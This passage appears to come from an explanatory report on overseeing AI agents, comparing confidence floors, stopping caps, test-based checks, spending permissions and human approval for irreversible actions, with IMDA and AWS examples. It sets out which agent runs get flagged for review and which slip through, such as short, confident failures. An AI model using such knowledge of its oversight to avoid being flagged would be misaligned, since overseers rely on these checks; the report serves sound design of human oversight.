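Flagging a run when either rule applies takes 250 reviews and catches 110 failures. That is 90 more reviews and 30 more failures than with the floor alone, so if a review costs $25, each additional failure caught costs $75. Flagging a run only when both rules apply takes 70 reviews and catches 50 failures. This sends fewer successful runs to review but misses three quarters of the failures.

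Before adopting the combination, the operator should compare it with a stricter floor that also sends 250 runs to review. The stricter floor might find as many failures, and it would be easier to maintain. Neither is likely to catch many of the 90 failed runs that were short and confident.

Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose system fills in security questionnaires, combines a threshold with a cap in a different way. According to IMDA, a judge model and a set of automatic metrics score each answer, and the agent revises it until it passes both. The software ends the run after three failed attempts. The threshold applies to a check against retrieved evidence rather than to the agent's own confidence, and the cap only prevents endless revision. The case study reports that a task that took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes, but gives no error rate for the answers that passed.

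### Tests, permissions and approvals

Checks on the work itself can find failures that are both short and confident. *Done, But Still Working* compares one such check with the percentile cap on the same runs. The cap saved 13% to 21%, while stopping once the tests had passed saved 26% to 31% and kept the success rate within 3 points of running to the end. With corrected scoring on fresh tasks, the success rate was 3.9 points lower than running to the end, so passing tests didn't always mean the work was finished. Waiting for the tests to pass twice saved less, 18% to 23%.

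Permissions reduce the cost of a failure but don't predict one. If an agent can refund at most $100, and a wrong refund costs no more than that, the confidence floor for a $25 review falls from 0.95 to 0.75. If a backup makes a $500 mistake reversible for $40, the floor falls to 0.375. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, caps the total its payroll agent can transfer each month, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorized limits.

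For irreversible actions, requiring human approval every time is simpler than relying on a confidence floor. If a wrongly deleted database costs $50,000 and a review costs $25, the cost formula gives a floor of 0.9995. To support that number, an operator would need about 6,000 labeled deletions at that score without a single failure, and few operators will ever have such records.

Approvals work only if there are few enough requests for people to read. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, also described by IMDA, lets the agent read files freely but asks before it edits them or runs shell commands. When a command is hard to read, the assistant explains it in plain language. It remembers some approvals but asks again if a later command looks suspicious. AWS recommends automatically filtering out clear policy violations so reviewers see only the ambiguous cases. It also recommends setting a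 timeout that sends the request to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. For an irreversible action, the safe default is not to take it.
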